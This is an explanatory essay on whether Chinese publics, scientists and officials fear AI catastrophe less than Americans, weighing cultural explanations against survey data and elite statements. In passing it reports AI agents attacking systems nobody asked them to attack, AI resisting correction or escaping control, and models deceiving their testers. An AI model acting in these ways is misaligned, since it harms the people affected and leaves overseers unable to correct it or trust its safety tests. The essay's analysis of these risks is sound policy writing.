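# Cultural and philosophical explanations of Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe, and their critics

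## What is the disagreement about Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe?

Many writers on artificial intelligence believe that people in China worry less than people in the West about AI destroying humanity or escaping human control. Some attribute the difference to culture, citing Confucian and other traditions that prize harmony, Chinese science fiction with few robot uprisings, or a national faith that technology will lift the country out of poverty and weakness. Critics reply that these explanations treat 1.4 billion people as if they all thought alike, and that Chinese scientists and officials have also warned of the dangers. The two sides disagree about both whether the difference exists and what would explain it.

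The question matters in practice because Americans use their answers to it to argue about their own policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument common in the AI industry: the United States ought to slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so nobody can. The argument depends on the claim that China won't slow down, which Thompson had often heard from people who had just said they were no experts on China.

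### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two colleagues publicly backed this up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

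Chinese readers heard about the warning quickly. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a report from the state-run newspaper Global Times that the news site Guangming Online carried on the morning of 10 September. The report included both the warning and the qualification that nobody was describing an imminent threat. So ignorance of the warnings is a poor explanation of Chinese scepticism, at least among people who follow the news.

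Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the development of the most capable models. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model library Hugging Face. His plan, which did not call for an end to training models, was to put outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as that proved possible.

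In the same essay, Amodei also warned that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). When a reporter raised the essay at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody.

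Guo's charge of fearmongering could refer to talk of human extinction or to talk of a Chinese threat, but the words that follow it in the sentence, confrontation and competition, fit the Chinese threat better. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, leaves more room for the extinction reading, since it links the remark to calls for a slowdown from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI as well as to Amodei's argument about China. Still, the state press objected mostly to what was said about China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in Global Times, counts twelve mentions of the country in Amodei's essay and quotes a technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who called the argument hostile and groundless. A day later, in the same newspaper, Chen's *US AI race mind-set,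 fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) argued that declaring a winner in the AI race would not make the shared risks of AI any less real. Guo's remark is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese government thinks catastrophe unlikely, though it is good evidence that the government objected to who was giving the warning.

Foreign newspapers nonetheless treated Chinese scepticism as a fact that needed explaining. Lily Kuo of The New York Times asked on 27 September why China was sceptical. A day later, Lin (2026) wrote in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic") that China shrugged off the warnings and regarded the fear of losing control as a purely American problem.

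### What the warnings are about

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or mass death. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Either can happen without the other. A terrorist might cause a catastrophe by using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. People might also lose control of a system that does no harm beyond wasting electricity.

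The Anthropic researchers fear the two together, for roughly these reasons. As AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, each generation arrives sooner and people have less time to test it. Developers cannot yet ensure that a system has the goals they intended. A system with slightly wrong goals does little damage while it is weak, but once it is strong it has a reason to resist correction, which would stop it from reaching those goals. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

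Much of the worry about AI is about lost jobs, faked videos, surveillance and data theft rather than extinction. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Liu expects AI to match his specialist skill within a year and sees two possible futures. One is communism. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own the best machines and everyone else has to use much weaker ones. This view of AI is bleak, but in neither future does AI turn on people. Liu's post contradicts the claim that Chinese engineers find AI unthreatening, though it may still be true that they rarely talk about extinction.

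### Four things that "Chinese attitudes" can mean

"Chinese attitudes" covers public opinion, which researchers study through polls; the views of scientists and engineers, through papers and interviews; the statements of officials, through speeches and regulations; and the conduct of companies, through products and budgets. There is no reason to expect these four to agree, but writers often switch between them, usually without noticing.

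Commentators often treat official statements as evidence of the public mood. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke took an essay by the minister of state security as a glimpse of "the nation's biggest fears". The essay does not mention extinction, but a security minister can be expected to write about influence operations and cyberattacks. It is good evidence of the ministry's priorities and very weak evidence of what ordinary people in China worry about.

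Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms where Chinese technology workers gather. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Zhang notes that these views come from the group in China with the closest contact with American AI researchers. Because the group is unusual and the comments were made during an angry week, they are a poor basis for generalising about the Chinese public.

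A company can race to build AI while the people in it fear catastrophe, so its conduct is an unreliable substitute for evidence of what they believe. It is perhaps the most tempting substitute, because anyone can see it. Lin's account of a country that shrugs at the danger draws on AI companies that want to overtake their American rivals and on developers who think the American alarm hypocritical. But Hubinger thinks AI may kill everyone and works at a company that builds it, and VandeHei and Allen described the American companies as going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation. Liu expects to lose his career, a smaller harm, but gives a similar reason for carrying on at DeepSeek: other companies' models would develop anyway if he stopped. Chinese companies may also have a practical reason to do little safety research. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed,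 thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow whatever the Americans learn about alignment. A company with that plan might spend little on safety research and still believe the danger is real.

Scientists' views raise a different difficulty, since their fears depend on how they expect the technology to develop. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. American scientists more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software alone. Someone who expects slow development has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, whatever their philosophy. Qian connects these expectations to each country's resources. China has factories but too few advanced chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but less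 manufacturing.

The September exchange was also a flawed comparison because it set employees of an American laboratory against a Chinese diplomat. If we compare governments instead, Washington looks less worried than Beijing. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the same week that China published a new edition of its safety framework, which covers recursive self-improvement. I would not conclude from this that Americans are calmer than Chinese people, only that the result depends heavily on which speakers are compared.

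### The three cultural explanations

According to the harmony explanation, Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought sees human beings as part of an ordered whole, not as its masters. People from these traditions would therefore see an intelligent machine as one more thing to fit into that order, while people from a tradition that sets humanity above nature would see it as a usurper.

According to the science fiction explanation, Western audiences grew up with stories about machines that turn on their makers, and they think of that plot when they hear of an AI out of control. Chinese readers, on this account, have had fewer such stories, so they have no such plot in mind.

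The development explanation is based on recent history. Technology and growth made most Chinese families far richer within living memory, so people expect new technology to improve life. Chinese schools also teach that backwardness left the country open to foreign invasion from the Opium Wars to 1949, so people fear falling behind more than going too fast.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they compete with others that have little to do with culture, such as distrust of American motives, China's interest in catching up, or confidence that the state can switch AI off.

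### Five tests

People can easily invent cultural explanations for almost any national difference, and these explanations are hard to disprove. Five tests make disproving them more manageable.

1. The difference must exist on the question of catastrophe itself. Hopes for AI in general are not enough, because hope and dread can live in the same person. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and also that it could slip out of human control. A poll in which Chinese respondents expect more benefits from AI than Americans do leaves open what either group thinks about extinction.

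2. The supposed cause must differ between the countries. Take the suspicion that AI companies talk about doom for commercial reasons. Xiang voiced it in Beijing, but VandeHei and Allen report the same charge from American critics, who say that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations. A suspicion common to both countries cannot by itself explain a gap between them. Stories cross borders too: when Liu wanted an image of a ruined future, he took it from a Polish video game.

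3. The cause must reach the people concerned. A line in a classical text does nothing to a programmer's opinions unless it gets to the programmer somehow, through school, family, religion or political slogans. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, offered Thompson a theory about Americans that at least has the right form. He thinks the people building AI in the West took their vision of the future from novels they read when young, such as those of Iain M. Banks. This names a group, a set of books and a time of life, so someone could check it. (It also complicates the usual story about science fiction, because the books Schneider has in mind are utopias. Coxon, by contrast, compared the development of AI to *Terminator* in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).)

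4. The explanation must fit changes over time. Traditions change over generations, and attitudes to AI have been changing within months. Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023 and came round to slowing down only in 2026. Zhang reports that Chinese technologists until recently felt they shared both ideals and business sense with their American colleagues, and turned furious on discovering that some Americans saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War. If the gap widened in September because Americans grew more frightened and Chinese engineers grew angrier, Confucius did not widen it. A defender can answer that tradition shapes how people respond to the same news. That is a fair reply, but it makes tradition only part of the cause, and the defender then has to say what the other part is.

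5. The explanation must fit other countries. If harmony-oriented thought calms people about AI, then Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which share much of the Confucian inheritance, should be calm as well. If rapid development does it, we should find the same confidence in fast-growing countries with quite different religions and philosophies, and less of it in places that have been rich for a long time. And if the cause is Hollywood's killer robots, fear should be common wherever people watch the films. One exception would not sink any of these accounts, since a cause can work in one place and be drowned out in another. A long run of exceptions would be much harder to explain away.

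## What do surveys show about Chinese optimism and fear?

People in China are about twice as likely as people in the United States to tell pollsters that AI will do more good than harm. This gap appears in several surveys and is too large to be explained by who happened to answer. There is much less evidence on whether people think AI might destroy humanity. The fullest Chinese figures come from students at two elite universities in April 2024, while the American figures come mostly from national polls that worded the question differently.

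### The gap in optimism

Most claims about Chinese optimism are based on one survey. Each year, the polling company Ipsos asks people around the world whether they agree with a list of statements about AI, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI reprints the results in its annual AI Index. The *AI Index Report 2026* uses the survey conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for that year separately, and they may not appear in the company's own reports.

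Writers quote the gap between China and the United States as 85% to 45%, 83% to 39% or 84% to 38%. The first two pairs are the shares of respondents who agreed, in different years, that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Zilan Qian, the Oxford researcher whom Thompson interviewed, gives the 2025 result in the magazine Asterisk as more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans. The Chinese figure was probably about 87%, since 78% agreed in 2022 and Stanford HAI reports a rise of nine points since then. The 83% and 39% come from the 2024 survey, reported in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. The third pair measures agreement with a different statement, that AI products "make me excited", according to Developments Today's *A widening global split over artificial intelligence*.

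The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran the other large survey, which reached 48,340 people in 47 countries. *The East-West AI divide*, a New York Times article reprinted in 2026 by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that 69% of people in China and 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks.

| Survey | What respondents agreed with | China | United States |
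|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2022 | More benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
| Ipsos 2024 | More benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 39% |
| Ipsos 2025 | More benefits than drawbacks | about 87% | under 45% |
| Ipsos 2025 | AI products make me excited | 84% | 38% |
| KPMG and Melbourne 2025 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% |

The KPMG gap is 34 points, smaller than the Ipsos one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the Chinese responses. The wording may be part of the reason. A question about the drawbacks of products and services brings to mind a clumsy chatbot, whereas a question about the risks of AI prompts people to think about what could go badly wrong. The two surveys also had different samples, which may also explain some of the difference. Still, the KPMG question is probably the better measure of fear.

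The Ipsos gap has hardly changed, at 43 points in 2022, 44 in 2024 and more than 40 in 2025, because both publics warmed to AI at about the same pace. Ipsos published the first of those results in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before extinction became a regular subject in the news. Chinese respondents were therefore already more hopeful before the current debate about catastrophe began, so their hopefulness is unlikely to be mainly a response to it.

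Chinese optimism more likely comes from ordinary expectations about work and convenience. In the 2025 wave, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56% worldwide. They were also among the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs, and only 33% thought it would make their own job better.

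### Could the samples have produced the gap?

Both surveys recruited respondents online. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies, such as Nigeria, include too many young, urban and educated people. In China, such a panel would miss many villagers and old people, who may well use AI less and like it less. However, Stanford HAI also notes that the differences between countries in the KPMG survey remain after the researchers control for age and education.

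Sampling bias may exaggerate the gap between China and the United States, but the samples would have to be extremely unrepresentative to account for all of it. Suppose that online panels reach only half of Chinese adults, and that 87% of that half think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. That group alone would be 43.5% of all adults, so the national figure would fall to the American 45% only if just 3% of the other half agreed. People who join panels may be unusual even among those who are online, so the true figure could easily be 75% rather than 87%, which would still be well above the American one.

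A tendency to agree with whatever a pollster says, which might be more common in China, can't fully explain these results, because Chinese respondents agreed far less often with the negative statement. Fewer than half said that AI products made them nervous, while 84% said that the same products excited them.

Political caution is harder to dismiss, since it would both raise reported excitement and lower reported nervousness. The Chinese government promotes AI heavily. In a plan issued in August 2025, it called for AI to penetrate more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and, according to The Star, promised "higher-quality, beautiful lives". A person who tells a stranger that AI does more harm than good is mildly contradicting that plan. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how many people held back for this reason. The effect would probably be small for a question about consumer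 products and larger for one about the state.

Pollsters often have no Chinese figures for questions of the second kind. Stanford HAI charts how much people in 30 countries trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States ranks last, at 31%, and China is not included. In the autumn of 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults for Google in 21 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not China. These comparisons therefore don't directly support the common and plausible suggestion that Chinese people are calm because they trust their government to control AI.

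### What people mean by a favourable answer

Qian doesn't dispute the figures and thinks some of the enthusiasm is genuine, but she objects to the questions. Pollsters ask whether AI is beneficial, whether people trust it and whether they are willing to accept it. She thinks someone who is glad about AI and someone who feels they have no choice could give the same answers.

She compares calling AI "beneficial" to how Chinese people talk about learning English. Many call English beneficial because it stands for modern life and the future, though they may have little practical use for it. They might similarly call AI beneficial because it seems too important to miss. The word also doesn't specify who benefits. A respondent who thinks AI is good for the nation but bad for people in their own line of work would have to fit both beliefs into one answer.

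"Trust" is at least as ambiguous. It could mean confidence in the technology, in a chatbot's output, or in AI as a source of opportunities too important to miss. KPMG measured trust as willingness to rely on AI's output and share information with it at work, and by that measure 73% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, against about half of Americans. But an employee whose boss expects everyone to use AI has to rely on it, whatever they think of it. "Accept" is ambiguous too, since people can accept AI because they want it or because they think they can't avoid it. Qian reports that 95% are willing to accept AI, alongside 49% who believe it will replace jobs.

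Qian's explanation is that the mass layoffs of the 1990s taught Chinese workers that anyone who failed to adapt to a big change would get no help. In 2026 thousands of people queued outside technology companies so that engineers could install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, even though the state had warned about its security. A survey of the people in line would have recorded a lot of enthusiasm, but Qian interprets their behavior as fear of being left behind.

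Qian's criticism seriously weakens the questions about accepting and trusting AI as evidence of optimism. It weakens the question about excitement less, because a person who is merely resigned to AI has little reason to say that it excites them. Chinese hopes about jobs also fit poorly with the idea that most of the optimism is hidden dread, though a large minority could still be anxious. Even if Qian is entirely right, the fear she describes is of becoming obsolete, and we can't infer from it whether the same people worry that AI will escape human control.

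### Expecting benefit and fearing catastrophe

A favourable answer is compatible with a high estimate of the danger. Imagine a woman in Chengdu who thinks AI has a 90% chance of making life better and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. She scores the better life at +20 and the catastrophe at −100. Her overall expectation is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 18 − 10 = +8.

The result is positive, so she can honestly say that the benefits outweigh the risks, even though she puts the chance of catastrophe about as high as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does.

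Now imagine a man in Ohio who assigns the same probabilities but scores the catastrophe at −1,000. His total is 18 − 100 = −82, so he says the risks outweigh the benefits, as would anyone with these probabilities who scored the catastrophe below −180. A poll would record him as a pessimist and the first person as an optimist, although they agree about how likely AI is to destroy us.

Hardly anyone does this calculation when answering a survey. People who hear "products and services" seem more likely to think of the apps on their phones and not consider extinction at all. If so, their answers have even less to do with catastrophe than the example suggests.

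Polls show that some people are both optimistic and nervous about AI. Across the countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, an average of 59% said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said it made them nervous. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have said both.

### The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked Chinese students directly about catastrophe. On 18–20 April 2024 they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through Treehole, a pair of online forums open only to current students, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan (up to about $2.80). About 60% of respondents were men, which the researchers believe matches the two student bodies.

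Corvino and Li took much of their wording from American surveys, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities, so they could compare the results. The American figures below also come from Corvino and Li. These figures mostly date from 2022 and 2023 and describe adults in general.

| Question | Yes or agree | Neutral or unsure | No or disagree | American adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
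| Worried about AI's effects on my daily life | 31% | 20% | 49% | 72% worried little or not at all |
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for six months | 35% | 21% | 43% | 51–61% in favour |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% | 55–82% in favour |
| AI will be developed safely without US–Chinese cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% | not asked |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% | 44% thought it likely |
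| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |

The students were as optimistic as Chinese respondents in the Ipsos surveys, and most of them rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. The apparent 27-point gap between them and Americans on that question comes from two polls that asked slightly different things. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", and report the answers as agreement or disagreement. The American figure comes from a 2023 YouGov poll that asked 1,000 adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction (17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely"). A student could think extinction somewhat likely in the very long run and not worry about it. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within 10 or 50 years, it got lower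 estimates than YouGov had.

When asked to rank the most likely causes of human extinction, students put AI that does not share human goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the ranking is weak evidence that Chinese students are unusually complacent. When asked which dangers of AI concerned them most, the students gave surveillance or loss of privacy the most first choices (27%), followed by existential risk. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, misinformation moved ahead of existential risk, which still ranked above inequality, bias and political tension.

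These two results are consistent. Someone can think nuclear war is far more likely than AI to end humanity, and still regard extinction as one of the most troubling things about AI because it would be so much worse than the other harms. But the second result is evidence against the idea that this generation has never thought about AI causing extinction.

The students' doubts about how capable AI will become can explain only part of their calm. Just half thought that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, and those who doubt this have an obvious reason not to fear a takeover. But even if every student who saw a threat to humanity was in the half who expected AI to surpass us, only about a third of that half (17 out of 50) would have seen one. So about two thirds or more of those who expected or allowed for smarter-than-human AI either denied that it threatened humanity or were unsure. Something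 else must also explain their calm, perhaps confidence in engineers or governments, or the kind of cultural inheritance that later sections examine.

Nearly a third of the students worried about AI's effects on their own lives, and the share who were unworried was well below the American share, which reverses the usual order. A majority rejected the statement that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Corvino and Li take this as support for cooperation. Most of it must be, but the majority would also include pessimists who expect AI to be unsafe with or without it. Although 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, 35% favoured a six-month pause in developing large systems, so at least 15% must have held both views. The student gap on a pause, at 16 to 26 points, is much narrower than the gap on general benefit.

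### How far the student survey can be trusted

Corvino and Li say that their results do not describe the Chinese population, and note that respondents in an authoritarian country may give the answers officials want. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Their support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches government policy, and it is impossible to tell how much of it was sincere.

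There are some signs that the students spoke fairly freely. More than a third endorsed a pause, despite a national drive to develop AI. Their leading worry was surveillance, and their government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Students who mainly wanted to please the authorities would surely have chosen something else, although some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies. On extinction, it isn't obvious which answer a cautious student would consider safer, because Chinese leaders also talk about the danger of losing control of AI.

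Translation is a smaller problem. "Transformative AI", the usual English term for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, has no natural Chinese equivalent, so the questionnaire used a common phrase meaning "frontier AI". That phrase suggests the newest models more than an upheaval, so it may have made some questions sound less alarming than they did in English.

A bigger problem is that the surveys compare different kinds of people. Corvino and Li conclude that advanced Chinese students worry less about extinction than their "counterparts" in Europe and the United States, but the American polls questioned adults of all ages and levels of education. Pew Research Center results reprinted by Stanford HAI show how much this can matter. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts. Of the experts, 73% expected AI to have a good effect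 on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. That 50-point difference within one country is bigger than any difference between China and the United States in the Ipsos figures.

Students at Tsinghua are not AI experts, but they have better prospects than most people, and many are training for technical careers. They also rated their knowledge of AI higher than the Peking students rated theirs, and were less inclined to believe that AI would ever surpass human beings. So some of the gap on extinction may reflect differences between elite students and everyone else, and have little to do with China. Asking students at Stanford and MIT the same questions in the same month would have tested this better than all the national polls.

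### Zeng Yi's surveys

Corvino and Li also describe earlier work by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which is run by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2023 the centre asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Some 76% thought that people could achieve it, and most of them thought that this would not happen before 2050. (Corvino and Li add that about 90% expected it only "after 2120". The number fits badly with the statement about 2050, and is best left alone until someone confirms it.)

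These respondents were much readier than the students to believe in very capable AI, even though both groups were well informed. The difference may lie in the questions, since it is easier to agree that something is possible than that it will happen one day. The dates these respondents gave matter more for fear, and they fit Qian's observation that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly. But the answers are from 2023, and AI has advanced so fast since then that many of the respondents probably now expect it sooner.

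The centre also asked a Chinese sample about pausing "giant AI experiments", the subject of a famous open letter that year. Of the respondents, 27% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% more supported a pause on all research into large models. If these were separate answers to one question, about a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the students a year later. Over 90% favoured compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. People who oppose a pause may therefore still want strict control, so their opposition doesn't show that they are unworried.

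### American polls on extinction

The American figures have become much more prominent since September 2026, and they show how much the answers depend on the question asked. On 13–15 September, within days of the warnings from Anthropic, the polling company Public First surveyed Americans online for the news site Politico. The Russian state news agency Sputnik gives the fullest breakdown in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) ("Poll: most Americans think the risk of AI destroying humanity is real"). It reports that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, and 15% saw a small one, so 78% saw at least some risk. Another 7% saw no risk, and the rest gave no answer.

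News outlets reported this result differently. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted only the first two groups, leaving out those who saw a small risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gave the figure as about two thirds. Landymore's headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), made the strongest claim, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified of AI.

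Two other polls support the more cautious reading. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using it to harm each other. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In that survey, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but nearly all of them cared more about something else, and only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two top issues.

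| Poll | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | Extinction very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Students at two Chinese universities | AI could threaten the human race | 17% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | US registered voters | Extinction likely | 27% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Americans, online | Any risk of destroying humanity | 78% |
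| Public First, September 2026 | Americans, online | Destruction almost certain | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | Concerned about human survival | 73% |

The students' 17% cannot be meaningfully compared with the American figures. Set beside the 78% in the Public First poll, it makes China and the United States look very different, while the 17% of Americans who think destruction almost certain makes them look alike. A student who disagreed that AI could threaten humanity might still have ticked "small risk" if the questionnaire had offered it, and would then have joined the 78%. The students also answered before the September shock. The Public First poll was probably taken when American fear was near a peak, although Quinnipiac's result suggests that the fear had not faded by the end of the month.

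Support for a pause is a slightly better basis for comparison, because people are choosing a policy rather than estimating a probability. In the Public First poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted to carry on. 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries if that made AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead. Among the Chinese students surveyed in 2024, 43% opposed a pause and 35% supported one. The two groups lean in opposite directions, but each has a large minority on the other side.

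Neither the student survey nor Zeng's has a question that matches Public First's. The Ipsos survey does have a Chinese sample, but none of the eleven statements that Stanford HAI charts from it mentions extinction or loss of control. They cover topics such as benefits, nervousness, personal data and discrimination. The closest comparison is still between the students' 17% and YouGov's 44%. The gap is wide and the support for a pause points the same way, so a real difference in fear is more likely than not. The size of that difference among ordinary adults is unknown, because the 17% comes only from students. A pollster could settle much of this by asking national samples in both countries the same question about extinction in the same week, with the same time limit and choice of answers.

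## What do Chinese scientists, officials and company leaders say about AI catastrophe?

Chinese elites have said much more on record about AI catastrophe than the Chinese public has. Several of the country's most eminent AI scientists have warned of human extinction. Xi Jinping has called for measures against loss of control, and a standards committee under the internet regulator has described a future in which AI competes with people for power. Company leaders have mostly talked about other subjects.

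### Scientists who have warned of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Zeng Yi, whose centre ran the surveys of Chinese researchers described above, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Signing committed them to the view that extinction is a serious enough possibility to plan for, but not to any estimate of its likelihood or any particular policy.

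Zeng has gone much further in his own words. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar remarks, including a 2024 interview in which Zeng expected a superintelligence to see people as people see ants. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. It compiled the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, and included no sceptics.)

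Zeng, by then a professor at Renmin University, repeated the warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. The nationalist news site Guancha used his remark as the headline of its report, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) ("The risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed"), so the message was not only for foreigners. According to the report, Zeng's reason was that nobody has yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He also argued that nobody can build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, so people should never let one decide for them. His concern is partly that people will give control away, while the Anthropic researchers worry more about a capable system that resists correction.

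Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in the field, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to existential risks. Deception makes safety tests unreliable, because an AI that can fool its testers can pass without being safe.

Yao and Zhang also helped to start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI development. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its power. Both men signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit. Its signatories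 wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This demand goes further than Amodei's in September 2026, which would let companies go on training models.

These scientists are well connected in China. Yao and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, as does Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. MIRI lists Xue among those who have expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but the only remark it quotes from him is a complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented, so his inclusion is weaker evidence of such concern than that of some others.

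### Scientists who think the danger remote

Other Chinese researchers reject the worry, or at least its urgency, often for technical reasons. In a 2018 essay for the magazine of the China Computer Federation, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued that mainstream AI research had never aimed at "strong AI" and that existing techniques would not lead to it by themselves. But he still thought strong AI could be harmful, and that serious researchers should leave it alone. The essay appeared almost five years before ChatGPT, and its technical premise looks much weaker now.

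More recently, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a comprehensive report on AI safety that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in every area. But it gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered the near-term likelihood low.

This may well be the most common view among informed people in China, although nobody has counted how many hold it. It fits Zilan Qian's observation that Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to come slowly.

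### Xi Jinping and the diplomats

Chinese diplomats talked about keeping control of AI before Xi did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That November China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. All of these were statements to foreigners, and China had an interest in looking responsible.

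Xi's remarks of 25 April 2025 are harder to discount on that ground, because he made them to the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party. He said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. But the official summary of the session does not mention extinction, and much of it is about making China self-reliant in chips and software.

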